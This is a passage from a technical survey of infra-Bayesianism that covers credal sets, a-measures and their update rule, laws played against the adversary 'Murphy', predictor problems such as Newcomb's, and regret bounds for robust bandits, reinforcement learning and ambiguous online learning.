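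A newer rule called Alpha Cut is meant to speed up learning by discarding distributions that predicted the evidence badly. Peden and colleagues set it to drop any that gave the evidence less than 75% of the probability that the best one gave it. This prevents inertia, since even a vacuous set now narrows. But a single toss that lands heads is enough to rule out a fair coin, and if every toss lands heads, a player who began with a vacuous set never narrows the probability of heads beyond 0.75 to 1. The player can also end up paying 0.6 for a bet on heads and 0.6 for a bet on tails, a certain loss of 0.2. The Alpha Cut player earned no more than the player who conditioned every distribution.

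The rule that did best, Calibration, derives its range of probabilities from statistical confidence intervals. It started from complete ignorance and matched the ordinary Bayesian, but only with an unusually lax significance level of 0.5 and the same optimistic decision rule. A player who follows it can also accept a series of bets over time that together guarantee a loss. Peden and colleagues found no theory that represents ignorance better than ordinary Bayesianism without giving up some coherence or earnings, but they have not proved that such a theory is impossible.

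The simulation also favours the ordinary Bayesian in a way that matters for value learning, because realizability holds. The coin has a fixed bias, and the flat prior covers every possible bias. The lost earnings therefore show how much a learner loses through imprecision when its model is right. The simulation did not compare the players when the model is wrong, which is the case credal sets are supposed to help with.

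## What does infra-Bayesianism add, and what does it put in place of the grain of truth?

Infra-Bayesianism uses credal sets and the maximin rule, adds a way of updating that leaves good plans intact, and builds a theory of learning by acting on the result. Kosoy and Appel published the first version in August 2020 as a series of forum posts. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, written under the names Diffractor and Vanessa, they say that Appel had meant only to summarize Kosoy's earlier notes on "incomplete models", but the mathematics in the notes did not work out and the project took five months. They partly reinvented earlier work. According to adamShimi (2021) in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, a guide to the posts, they learned of Walley's work on imprecise probability only after finishing most of their own. The new parts were the mathematical objects that make the update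 possible and the connection to reinforcement learning.

### Distributions with a scale and an offset

An agent uses a probability distribution μ to turn a reward function f into an expected value. An a-measure does the same job with two extra numbers. It is a pair (λμ, c), in which λ is a scale and c an offset, neither of them negative, and it values f at

λ·E_μ[f] + c.

Rewards here lie between 0 and 1. If λ = 1/2 and c = 1/4, a reward function with an expected value of 0.6 under μ is worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. The scale λ records how probable the agent's observations so far were under μ. The offset c stores the reward expected under μ on branches that those observations have ruled out. Before any observations, the scale is normally 1 and the offset 0.

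An infradistribution is a set of a-measures, and the agent evaluates it by its lowest member. The lower expectation of f is therefore

E(f) = min of λ·E_μ[f] + c, over all (λμ, c) in the set.

The set has to be nonempty, closed and convex, like a credal set. It must also be normalized, so that a reward of 0 in every case has a lower expectation of 0 and a reward of 1 in every case has a lower expectation of 1. Another condition, upper completeness, requires the set to include everything that could join it without lowering the minimum for any f. Two sets with the same minimums lead to the same choices, so they ought to count as the same belief, and filling each set up with harmless members makes them identical. (Some of these harmless members have negative probabilities in places, but they never determine the minimum.)

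In the simplest case, every a-measure that can determine a minimum has scale 1 and offset 0. The infradistribution is then a credal set, and Kosoy and Appel call it crisp. In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that credal sets are enough for the basic intuition, but that she and Appel needed the more general objects for updating.

Kosoy prefers to describe an infradistribution without the set, using only the rule that assigns each reward function a value. For a single distribution this rule is linear, so the value of a fifty-fifty mixture of two reward functions is the average of their values. For an infradistribution the rule is concave, so the mixture's value is at least the average and sometimes more, as with the mixed bets on Ellsberg's urn. Kosoy and Appel proved that the two descriptions match exactly, so every rule that is concave, normalized, suitably continuous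 and never gives a lower value when rewards rise comes from exactly one infradistribution. Since ordinary probability theory is the linear case, many of its tools, including products, mixtures and conditioning, have counterparts for infradistributions.

### The update, and what it does to the urn

When an agent observes an event L, it has to know what its plan would have earned if L had not happened. Call this reward g. The agent then changes every a-measure in its set in the same way. It restricts μ to the cases in which L is true, and it adds to the offset the expected reward from the cases it has just removed:

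(λμ, c) → (λμ restricted to L, c + λ·E_μ[g, counted only outside L]).

Finally, it renormalizes the whole set by subtracting the lowest offset from every offset, then multiplying everything by one constant so that a reward of 1 in every case is again worth 1.

In the urn problem from the previous section, the agent planned to bet on black, then switched to red after learning that the ball was not yellow. Red has probability 1/3, black has some probability b up to 2/3, and a yellow ball pays 1 under either bet. The new update removes yellow from each distribution but adds the expected winnings from yellow, 2/3 − b, to the offset.

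| b | Weight left on red | Weight left on black | Offset from yellow | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Lowest | | | | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Red scores 1/3 and black 2/3, as they did before the draw, so the agent keeps its plan. Renormalizing changes nothing here, because the lowest offset is already 0 and each row's weights and offset add up to 1. The distribution with b = 0, which caused the reversal under the standard update, now gives the black bet 2/3, all of it from the offset.

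If yellow had paid nothing, the offsets would all be 0. Red would score 1/3 and black 0 before renormalization, and the agent would bet on red, as it would have planned. So the same news produces two different beliefs, depending on what yellow would have paid. When yellow pays 1, the belief gives any bet on red and black the same value as a single distribution with red at 1/3 and black at 2/3, as if the urn held no yellow balls. When yellow pays nothing, the belief gives any such bet the same value as certainty that the ball is red. Like Hanany and Klibanoff, Kosoy and Appel give up consequentialism to keep dynamic consistency.

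In general, the plan that was best before the update is still best after it. After the update, but before renormalization, the value of f under an a-measure is λ·E_μ[f inside L] + c + λ·E_μ[g outside L]. This equals the value, before the update, of the whole plan of receiving f if L happens and g if it doesn't, so the minimum over the set of a-measures is also unchanged. Renormalizing subtracts one constant from every option's value and multiplies by another, so it can't change which option is best.

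The offset also prevents a strange effect of the scale. Suppose that P gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and Q gave it only 0.01. If the agent kept scales but no offsets, any option would be worth at most 0.01 under Q, so Q would nearly always supply the worst case, even though it predicted the observation badly. Now suppose the plan would have earned 0.4 elsewhere under P and 0.9 elsewhere under Q. The offsets are 0.2 and 0.891. Every option is now worth between 0.2 and 0.7 under P and about 0.9 under Q, so the agent attends only to P. (If the plan earned nothing elsewhere under Q, then Q would usually still be the worst case, and the agent would still act on it, because it would have planned to.)

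With a single distribution, the offset adds the same amount to every option, and the update reduces to Bayes' rule. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) checked this in the first working implementation, described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Their infra-Bayesian agent, given one a-measure, made the same choices in four bandit problems as an ordinary Bayesian agent with the same hypotheses.

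The rule is equivalent to one that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already proposed. To compare two options after some news, the agent compares the complete plans that contain them, with both plans giving the same fixed outcome wherever the news would have been different. Kosoy and Appel's formulation turns this comparison of plans into a calculation on beliefs. Updating an infradistribution yields another infradistribution, so the agent can update again without returning to its original set. If the reward where the news would have been different stays fixed, updating twice in a row gives the same result as updating once on both pieces of news.

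Bayes' theorem also has a version for an agent that spreads prior weights over several infradistributions. After an observation, the agent multiplies each weight by how much the worst-case expected reward under that infradistribution would rise if the agent earned 1 rather than 0 from then on. This calculation holds fixed the reward the agent would get if the observation had not occurred. For a single probability distribution, the increase equals the probability of the observation. If the increase is zero, nothing the agent does from then on can improve the worst case under that infradistribution, so it drops out.

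An ordinary Bayesian can update without a reward function, but an infra-Bayesian needs one to calculate the offset. It also has to estimate the reward it would have received in situations it never reached, and adamShimi notes that the theory doesn't explain how to compute this.

### Laws and the game against Murphy

So far the agent has only bet on things it cannot influence. To cover the agent's whole interaction with its environment, a hypothesis must describe what could happen under each policy the agent might follow. A law does this by assigning every policy a credal set of distributions over complete histories, which are sequences of actions and observations. (Kosoy and Appel's original posts use the more general "belief function", which may assign sets of a-measures instead.) A law is an ordinary hypothesis if it assigns every policy exactly one distribution, and otherwise it is partial,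 meaning that it constrains the environment without fully specifying it.

An agent that accepts a law Λ plays a game against an imagined adversary called Murphy. The agent commits to a policy π, and Murphy, who can see it, picks whichever distribution in Λ(π) is worst for the agent. The most the agent can guarantee is the value of the law,

V(Λ) = max over π of min over P in Λ(π) of E_P[reward].

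Aryal and colleagues tested a simple case in which an infra-Bayesian agent chooses repeatedly between two arms, each of which pays 1 or nothing. Before every round, an unknown mechanism resets the probability of a payout to between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The agent plans for the worst case, in which both probabilities are as low as possible, so it always pulls arm 2, which guarantees it an average of 0.4 a round. Even a long run of better results from arm 1 would not change its choice, because an adversary could have arranged them. The agent did better in the worst case than Bayesian agents that were certain of particular probabilities. That comparison somewhat favors the infra-Bayesian agent because, as the researchers point out, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the permitted range would also pull arm 2.

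This agent has a single law and learns nothing. Learning requires several laws and a prior over them. If law Λᵢ has prior weight wᵢ, the agent values a policy π at

Σ wᵢ · (min over P in Λᵢ(π) of E_P[reward]).

Murphy picks the worst case separately within each law, but can't change the weights between laws. So the designer has to decide which uncertainties get probabilities. Suppose an agent thinks a disaster it can't prevent might destroy it. If its only law leaves open whether the disaster happens, its worst-case value is 0 whatever it does, so it has no reason to prefer one policy to another. If the disaster instead has its own law with a weight of 5%, that law adds nothing to the value of any policy, so the agent's choice depends only on the other 95%.

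Using laws also removes a redundancy. If we describe partial knowledge by listing the environments that might be real, different lists can amount to the same thing. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons and a light turns red or green. One list contains two environments, one where the light is always red and one where it is always green. A longer list adds two more, in which the left button gives one colour and the right button the other. If the agent doesn't randomize, the longer list makes no difference, because the shorter one already allows either colour after either button. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore treat the map from policies to sets of possible histories as more fundamental than a list of environments.

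### Learning half of a sequence

Kosoy's standard illustration is an infinite sequence of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a rule and the odd-numbered bits may be anything. The law "every even bit is 0" corresponds to the credal set of all distributions that make each even bit 0 with certainty. The set includes distributions under which the odd bits are random, follow a pattern, or come from a process that no computer could reproduce. Other laws might require the even bits to be all 1s, or to alternate.

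Suppose an agent guesses each bit and earns 1 for a correct guess. If it knows that the even bits are 0, it can guarantee an average of 1/2 by getting those right, even if it gets every odd bit wrong. If it can also toss a coin that Murphy can't predict, it can guess the odd bits at random and guarantee 3/4. An agent that starts with several laws rules out the false ones as the even bits come in, without having to work out what produces the odd bits.

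Filan asked Kosoy why a Bayesian could not average over all the distributions in such a set. She replied that the average is a single distribution, so it also makes definite predictions about the odd bits, and these may be wrong. How much this matters depends on the Bayesian's hypotheses. Suppose that the even bits are 0 nine times in ten and the odd bits are all 1. The Bayesian has two hypotheses. The first gives every bit a 90% probability of being 0, which is right for the even bits but wrong for the odd ones. The second gives each even bit a 40% probability of being 0 and each odd bit 50%. Ten typical even bits, nine 0s and one 1, favour the first hypothesis by about 250 to 1. But ten odd bits favour the second by nearly ten million to 1. Together, the twenty bits favour the second by about 40,000 to 1, even though the first is right about the even bits.

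An ordinary hypothesis is tested as a whole, so a mistake about one part of the world can make a learner reject the truth about another. A law that allows any odd bits avoids this problem, because the odd bits can't contradict it. A Bayesian designer could get the same protection here by making every hypothesis treat the odd bits as fair coin tosses. The odd bits' likelihoods would then cancel, and only the even bits would affect which hypotheses the agent favours. But the agent would still believe that the odd bits were fair coin tosses, and someone who could predict them better might exploit this by offering it bets.

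### What has to be true instead

Infra-Bayesianism replaces the grain of truth with the requirement that the prior give positive weight to at least one true law. A law is true if, for every policy, the real environment's distribution over histories lies in the credal set that the law assigns to that policy. A true law can be a partial hypothesis, so the environment may be too complicated for the agent to describe fully, as long as the agent can describe some property of it.

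According to Kosoy, a Bayesian agent is in effect certain that the whole world is simple enough for it to compute, since all its hypotheses are, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent needs only some aspect of the world to be that simple.

In return, the agent gets a weaker guarantee. If the class of laws is learnable, an agent that cares enough about the distant future will earn, in the long run, nearly V(Λ) or more for every true law Λ in the class. Regret bounds describe how quickly it gets there. Several laws can be true at once, so the agent must earn at least about as much as the highest V(Λ) among them. But this value is a worst-case guarantee, and the best policy for the real environment might earn much more.

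This guarantee is the reason to plan for the worst case. If a law is true, the real environment is one of Murphy's options, so the agent can't do worse than the minimum over those options. Planning for the best case, for example, would give no such guarantee.

A designer can satisfy the new assumption trivially by including the law that permits everything, which is always true but usually guarantees almost nothing. Getting a better guarantee requires laws that rule things out, and each restriction could be wrong. If every informative law in the class is false, the agent is misspecified in much the same way as a Bayesian whose hypotheses are all false. The designer of a value learner therefore needs statements about people that are certainly true and still informative enough to act on.

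### Games against other learners

The grain of truth was hardest to justify when two agents reason about each other. The new assumption removes this problem in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose Alice knows the payoffs but has no idea how Bob will play. She can adopt the law that Bob may do anything, which is always true. Her maximin policy then guarantees her an average payoff of v, the value of the game. If Bob reasons the same way, he guarantees himself −v. Because the payoffs add up to zero, neither can get more than this on average, and their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Neither needs a true model of the other or a shared oracle. If they don't know the payoffs at first, they can use one law for each possible set of payoffs and approach the same result over time, provided this class of laws is learnable.

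Kosoy told Filan that this result is trivial, because an infra-Bayesian agent already imagines it is playing a zero-sum game. The same law may guarantee little when the players' interests partly agree. Suppose Alice and Bob each decide whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching a stag takes both of them and is worth 4 to each, hunting a stag alone is worth 0, and a hare is worth 3. If Alice assumes Bob may do anything, she hunts hares, which guarantees her 3. If Bob reasons the same way, they never get the 4 that both would prefer.

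To do better, Alice needs a law that restricts what Bob might do, such as "Bob hunts stags if I did so last time". The law has to be true of Bob, who is also learning and whose behaviour depends on his own laws about Alice. The grain-of-truth problem therefore returns in a milder form, because each player's class must contain a law that is both true and useful about a player who is learning from the same class. In 2021 Kosoy conjectured, in an area she had not yet developed, that infra-Bayesian agents end up playing only rationalizable strategies, which are those a player could defend as the best reply to some belief about opponents who are rational in the same sense. Such a result would also guarantee each player at least the maximin payoff among these strategies. Even if the conjecture is true, it would not guarantee that Alice and Bob cooperate, because hunting hares is rationalizable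 in the stag hunt.

### Environments that predict the agent

Some environments respond to the agent's policy as well as to its actions. For example, a person who knows how a robot behaves may hide the biscuits before it enters the kitchen. Kosoy treats such environments as a special case of non-realizability, because an agent generally can't have a complete model of something that has a complete model of it.

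*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a newer introduction by Brittany Gelb that Kosoy and Appel now recommend over their own posts, includes a thought experiment about a bettor who faces such a predictor. There are two yes-or-no questions, each as likely to have one answer as the other. The predictor picks one of them, and the bettor wins 1.10 for a correct answer, loses 1 for a wrong one, or declines to bet. A Bayesian who assumes that the choice of question has nothing to do with its answers expects to gain 0.05 a round. But it will be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so a predictor that knows the facts and the bettor's habits can pick a question it gets wrong in the other three quarters. The bettor then loses 0.475 a round on average. An infra-Bayesian whose law leaves the choice of question open sees that any bet could lose money on average, and declines. (A Bayesian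 that took the predictor's abilities into account would decline as well, but it would need a hypothesis about how the predictor chooses.)

Newcomb's problem shows the dependence on policy explicitly. In the version that Aryal and colleagues use, a transparent box holds 1 and an opaque box holds either 10 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts 10 in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes yields 1 more than taking the opaque box alone. But if the predictor is reliable, an agent that takes only the opaque box gets 10, while one that takes both gets 1.

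A law can express this directly, since it assigns possible histories to policies. If the policy is to take one box, the only possible history is one in which that box is full. But learning algorithms usually work with environments that react only to actions. To put the problem in that form, Kosoy and Appel let Murphy choose the prediction and add a fictional rule that the agent receives infinite reward if the prediction is false. Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so Murphy always predicts correctly. In the worst case, taking one box is worth 10 and taking both is worth 1, so the agent takes one. With a perfect predictor, the agent never sees a false prediction, so nothing it observes can conflict with the rule. Kosoy and Appel later found a less artificial version, in which a false prediction leads to an empty set of possible outcomes, meaning that a false prediction is impossible. The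 minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the arithmetic is the same.

The translation fails when the agent could never observe that a prediction was wrong. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the larger one only if it expects that the agent, on seeing that box full, would leave the smaller one. Murphy can predict that the agent would take both, and leave the larger box empty. The agent never sees a full box, so it can't prove the prediction wrong, and it gets at most 1, whatever it would have done on seeing a full one. Kosoy calls the condition that rules out such cases pseudocausality. Roughly, what happens to the agent must not depend on what it would do in a situation that has no chance of arising. She suggests this may be a reasonable test of whether a decision problem is fair.

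Aryal and colleagues also ran Newcomb's problem with predictors of varying accuracy. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box is worth 10α on average and taking both is worth 11 − 10α, so one box is better when α is above 0.55. Their agent took one box above that threshold and both below it. But they had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

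## Which regret bounds have been proved for partial hypotheses?

A learner whose hypotheses are partial needs time to find out which of them are true. A regret bound limits how much reward the learner can lose in the meantime. Most known bounds are for the robust bandit, in which the learner repeatedly chooses among arms and each arm has an unknown credal set over outcomes.

Kosoy and Pathak describe the robust bandit as a game of T rounds between a learner and an adversary, who plays Murphy's part. Before the first round, Murphy secretly picks a true hypothesis from a class that the learner knows. Every round then has four steps:

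1. The learner picks an arm.
2. Murphy picks a distribution from the credal set that the true hypothesis assigns to this arm.
3. Chance draws an outcome from the distribution, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner collects a reward, which is a known function of the arm and the outcome.

Murphy can pick a different distribution each time and can base the choice on everything that has happened so far. The fourth step excludes hidden rewards, such as a person's unstated satisfaction.

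The value of an arm is its lower expectation under the true hypothesis, and V* is the value of the best arm. Robust regret compares the learner with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what Murphy will do:

R(T) = T·V* − (expected total reward of the learner).

This benchmark can be low. Suppose one arm has a mean reward of exactly 0.4, and the true hypothesis allows the other arm's mean reward to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. Then V* is 0.4. If the second arm in fact gives a reward of 0.8 in every round, a learner that always pulls the first arm gets half the available reward but has zero robust regret. The learner has to do better only if another true hypothesis in its class guarantees more, such as one under which the second arm's mean reward is at least 0.7.

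Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, chose this benchmark partly because a learner can't always do well against the usual one, the best policy in hindsight. They cite Tian and colleagues (2021), who showed that in some problems where each round has several steps, any learner's regret against that policy grows exponentially with the number of steps.

### Few arms and many arms

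When the number of arms, K, is small, older algorithms for adversarial bandits already achieve low robust regret. These algorithms assume nothing about how rewards change over time, and their expected regret against the best fixed arm in hindsight is on the order of √(K·T). The best arm under the true hypothesis has an expected reward of at least V* in every round, whatever Murphy does, so the best fixed arm in hindsight earns at least T·V* in expectation. The algorithms' robust regret is therefore also at most on the order of √(K·T).

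That bound is useless when the number of arms is very large or infinite. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, the thesis that introduced the setting, Kosoy (2024) proved bounds that don't depend on the number of arms. One of her examples is a city that sets its traffic lights every day. Two roads lead from a residential neighbourhood, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The expected traffic on the third road and the expected total number of trips to the beach and the cinema are unknown constants. But the residents may divide those trips differently from day to day, depending on the weather, the films or the traffic lights.

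A hypothesis in this example specifies the two constants and leaves the division open. An arm is a choice of four light durations, so there are infinitely many arms. Ordinary bandit theory doesn't apply because the residents' behaviour follows no fixed distribution. Adversarial bandit theory doesn't apply either, because it requires the reward to depend on the arm in some regular way. Drivers might change their habits abruptly when a red light becomes slightly longer. Kosoy's theorem still gives regret on the order of √T, up to logarithmic factors, relative to the setting that is best when drivers behave in the worst possible way the hypothesis allows.

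In the general version, d numbers describe each hypothesis. For every arm, these numbers determine m linear equations for the mean outcome, and the credal set contains every distribution whose mean satisfies them. The equations can vary with the arm in almost any continuous way.

Kosoy's algorithm is optimistic. Of the hypotheses the data have not ruled out, it selects the one that guarantees the highest reward and repeatedly pulls the best arm under that hypothesis. If the average reward is at least the guaranteed amount, the learner has no regret, because the true hypothesis has not been ruled out and guarantees no more. If the average reward is lower, the average outcome must violate the equations, and the learner can eventually discard the hypothesis.

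### Why the bound needs transversality

This argument assumes that a large shortfall in reward produces a large violation of the equations. For example, suppose the possible outcomes are the points (u, v) of a disc with radius 1, and the reward is u. One hypothesis says that the mean outcome of an arm lies on the line v = 0.6. The lowest u on this line within the disc is −0.8, so the hypothesis guarantees a mean reward of at least that much. If the mean actually lies on the line v = 0.59, then u is at least −0.807, and the shortfall is at most 0.007.

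Another hypothesis might put the mean on the line v = 1, which touches the disc only at (0, 1), so it guarantees a reward of 0. If the mean is at height 0.99 instead, u can be as low as −0.14. The equation is off by 0.01, as before, but the shortfall is about twenty times as large. In general, an error of ε at the point of contact allows a shortfall of about √(2ε). After n pulls, the learner can estimate the mean to within roughly 1/√n, so it can lose on the order of n^(3/4) before it detects the error, instead of √n.

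Transversality rules out such cases. It requires a constant σ between 0 and 1 such that, for every point that satisfies the equations but lies outside the set of possible outcomes,

distance to the set of outcomes ≥ σ · distance to the nearest permitted mean.

On a line that crosses the disc steeply, a point moving away from the permitted means also moves quickly away from the disc. On a tangent line, the point stays very close to the disc at first, so no positive σ works. With finitely many outcomes, the constant is positive for each credal set and is often large. Kosoy proved that the constant equals 1 when a hypothesis fixes the probability of one event given another, and is at least 1/k when the hypothesis fixes the probabilities of k logically independent events.

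### How good the linear bounds are

Up to logarithmic factors, the main term in Kosoy's upper bound is

R · d² · m^(5/6) · √T / σ,

where R measures the scale of the equations, somewhat like the condition number of a matrix. She also proved a bound that grows only with the logarithm of T when the hypotheses are far enough apart. One way to meet this condition is for the worst case of the best arm to exceed the best case of every inferior arm by a fixed margin.

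Her lower bounds show that regret must grow at least in proportion to d·√T, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case. Any bound of the form "a function of 1/σ, times √T" must grow nearly as fast as the square root of 1/σ, and a similar argument requires at least the cube root of R. The upper bound grows faster in all three quantities, in proportion to d², 1/σ and R. The thesis leaves open whether the bound must depend on m at all.

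The result for hypotheses that consist of inequalities instead of equations is more worrying. Kosoy constructed a class in which each hypothesis confines the mean outcome to half of a D-dimensional ball, and showed that regret for this class grows at least as fast as T^((D−3)/(D−1)). In 21 dimensions this is T^0.9, and a learner with exactly that regret would need ten billion rounds to reduce its average regret to 0.1 per round. Partial knowledge often takes the form "at least this much", so a theory limited to equations leaves out many natural hypotheses.

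### When is a class learnable at all?

Appel and Kosoy drop the linear structure and allow arbitrary credal sets. They build on the decision-estimation coefficient, which Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 for ordinary hypotheses. The coefficient measures how well a learner can earn reward while finding out which hypotheses are true.

Suppose the learner's current prediction, P, gives each action a distribution over outcomes, and the learner is about to draw an action a from a distribution p of its choice. For a hypothesis M, let V(M) be the reward that M guarantees. One version of the coefficient is

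min over p, max over M of [ V(M) − E(reward under P) − γ · E(D²(P(a), M(a))) ].

The first two terms are the learner's expected shortfall if M is true. D measures how far the prediction is from the nearest distribution that M allows, using the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The last term measures how much the learner can expect to find out by testing M against P, and γ is the weight given to this information. When the coefficient is small, the learner can choose p so that, whichever hypothesis is true, it either earns nearly what that hypothesis guarantees or learns that its prediction was wrong.

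The main change from the classical theory is that distance is measured to the nearest permitted distribution. If the prediction gives a coin a 0.5 probability of heads and M allows any probability from 0.3 to 0.6, the distance is zero, and tossing the coin can't reveal a conflict between the prediction and M.

For the regret bound, Appel and Kosoy use a version called the fuzzy coefficient, which chooses the best γ for a given budget of information ε². If dec(ε) is its largest value over all predictions P, their algorithm's regret is at most

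2T·dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

Here β bounds the learner's total prediction error over all rounds, α bounds the total amount by which it overestimates its rewards, and δ is the probability that these bounds fail. If dec(ε) is proportional to ε, the first term grows as √(β·T).

The predictions come from an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits, on average, if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions are far from what the hypothesis allows. The algorithm sets prices so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can win more than this total, so the bettor for a true hypothesis can't keep winning, and the predictions must settle close to what that hypothesis allows. For a finite class of N hypotheses, β is at most ln(2N/δ), which is about 19 for a million hypotheses and δ = 0.01, however many rounds the learner plays. A Bayesian learner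 whose prior contains the truth has a similar bound.

Partial hypotheses require an additional bettor. Suppose an arm's reward is 0.8, a hypothesis correctly places it at 0.7 or higher, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction agrees with the hypothesis, so its bettor has nothing to bet on, but the learner overestimates the arm's reward. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor that bets that rewards will fall below the market's predictions, which keeps α on the order of √T.

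The proof handles infinite classes by selecting finitely many hypotheses so that every other one is close to one of them, then slightly widening the selected hypotheses' credal sets. If any hypothesis in the original class is true, so is one of the widened versions. An ordinary Bayesian can't do this, because widening a single distribution turns it into a set.

Appel and Kosoy call a class learnable if some algorithm keeps regret below a constant times T^q for some q less than 1, whichever hypothesis is true. In their theory, a class is learnable if the coefficient dec(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the total prediction errors grow more slowly than T^p for some p less than 1. If dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can learn the class.

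These bounds determine whether a power law is possible, but often not its exponent. If dec(ε) scales as the square root of ε, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound as T^(1/2). If it scales as the cube root, they grow as T^(5/6) and T^(3/4). If dec(ε) is proportional to ε, the lower bound doesn't apply. The upper and lower bounds are much closer to each other in the corresponding theory for ordinary hypotheses.

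The general theory also improves Kosoy's result for linear hypotheses. The bound now grows with d instead of d², which matches her lower bound in both d and T. It still contains R and 1/σ, so the result still requires transversality.

### Robust reinforcement learning

The same framework covers problems in which actions change the learner's situation, as long as the situation resets regularly. A round becomes an episode of H steps, an arm becomes a policy for the whole episode, and the outcome is the resulting sequence of states and rewards. In the tabular case, there are finitely many states (S) and actions (A), and a hypothesis assigns each action in each state a credal set over the next state and reward. This setting is equivalent to a game against an opponent whose moves the learner can't see.

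Most earlier work on such robust decision processes assumes that the credal sets are balls around a known type of model, and that the learner can practise in a simulator that follows the model at the centre. Appel and Kosoy assume neither, and their learner has to learn from the environment in which Murphy chooses the transitions.

Appel and Kosoy's regret bound over T episodes is H·√(S³·A·T), up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound, by Tian and colleagues, was H²·(S·A)^(1/3)·T^(2/3), although one factor of H comes from a different reward scale. The new bound grows more slowly with T but faster with the number of states, S. After correcting for the scale and ignoring constants and logarithms, it is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷·A, which is 40 million episodes for ten states and four actions. The algorithm is also computationally inefficient, so the result mainly shows that a rate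 of √T is possible.

The proof replaces each hypothesis with a simplified one that is even more partial. For each state, the simplified hypothesis gives one recommended action and a lower limit on what that action leads to, and it sets no limits on the other actions. It is true whenever the original is, and low regret on it implies low regret on the original, so the learner never has to find out what the other actions do. Because these limits are inequalities, the proof also shows that Kosoy's negative result about inequalities does not extend to every class. That result concerned a continuum of arms, whereas the states and actions here are finite.

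Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, reports that Kosoy proved learnability for classes of partial hypotheses with finitely many hidden states, which the learner can't observe. The learner must be able to get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does, so there can be no traps. The theorem doesn't require resets. It shows that average regret tends to zero as the learner's time horizon grows, but it doesn't give a rate.

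### Predicting what is possible

Partial hypotheses are also useful for prediction, where there may be no reward. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), a hypothesis assigns each situation a set of possible labels, without probabilities. For example, physics limits where a car can be in the next second, but the driver decides which of those positions it reaches.

The learner sees a situation, predicts a set of labels and then observes one label. If the set misses the observed label, the learner has made an overconfidence mistake. If the set includes a label that the true hypothesis rules out, it has made an underconfidence mistake. The learner detects overconfidence mistakes immediately, but it may never detect underconfidence mistakes, because it only observes labels that the true hypothesis allows.

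This makes learning slower than in ordinary online prediction. Suppose there are 1,000 situations and two labels, 0 and 1. Under each of 1,000 hypotheses, one particular situation always produces 1 and the others can produce either label. When a situation comes up, the learner can predict {1} and risk seeing a 0, or predict {0, 1} and risk being underconfident without knowing it. An adversary can force 999 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, a learner with 1,000 hypotheses never has to make more than about ten mistakes, because each mistake can eliminate half of the hypotheses that remain.

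With infinitely many situations of this kind, the number of mistakes grows as √T. The adversary can show each situation up to √T times. If the learner never risks predicting {1}, the adversary makes that situation the special one, so all √T predictions were mistakes. If the learner predicts {1}, the adversary produces a 0 and moves on to the next situation, and there are enough rounds to do this √T times. A learner that predicts {0, 1} the first √T times it sees a situation, then tries {1}, makes at most about 2√T mistakes.

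Kosoy proved that for every hypothesis class with finitely many labels, the smallest achievable number of mistakes is bounded by a constant, grows as √T up to logarithmic factors, or grows in proportion to T. In ordinary online learning, only the constant and linear cases occur. These results assume that one hypothesis in the class is true.

*Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) studies a related task that doesn't always require a true hypothesis. The learner has to give one acceptable answer to each question, as a chatbot does, and a hypothesis lists all the acceptable answers. The paper compares three kinds of feedback: one acceptable answer, one acceptable answer and whether the learner's own was acceptable, or the complete list.

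When a hypothesis in the class is true, a different complexity measure for each kind of feedback determines the lowest achievable number of mistakes. For the case where none is true, Pour and colleagues bound regret, which they define as the learner's mistakes minus the number of rounds in which the best hypothesis gets the list of acceptable answers wrong. If the learner sees one acceptable answer per round and never hears whether its own was acceptable, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, even with only three hypotheses. If it does hear, regret grows no faster than √(T·log T) for a fixed number of possible answers and a class of finite complexity. The same rate holds in general if the learner sees the complete list, and for some classes regret stays below a constant. So a learner that only sees examples of good behaviour can do well if its class contains the truth,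 but may fail badly if it doesn't.

### Robust and agnostic guarantees compared

An agnostic guarantee, which needs no true hypothesis, is usually preferable to a robust one when it is available. In the example with 0.4 and 0.8, an agnostic learner would find that the second arm gives a reward of 0.8 and switch to it. Robust guarantees are useful where agnostic ones fail, as in the traffic problem, which has infinitely many arms, or in the multi-step problems where regret against the best policy in hindsight is exponential.

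A designer can also express an agnostic goal through partial hypotheses. For each policy in a class and each reward level v, the designer could include a law under which following the policy earns at least v per episode on average, and anything may happen otherwise. This law is true if the policy guarantees v in every episode. A learner with low robust regret over all these laws earns nearly as much as the best policy in the class guarantees. This is weaker than the usual agnostic result, which also covers policies that do well on average but badly in some episodes.

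Restating the goal this way does not make it easier to reach. In the password game, each string would have its own law, and the learner would still have to try the strings one at a time. Kosoy's linear bounds avoid this problem because one observation can count against many hypotheses at once.

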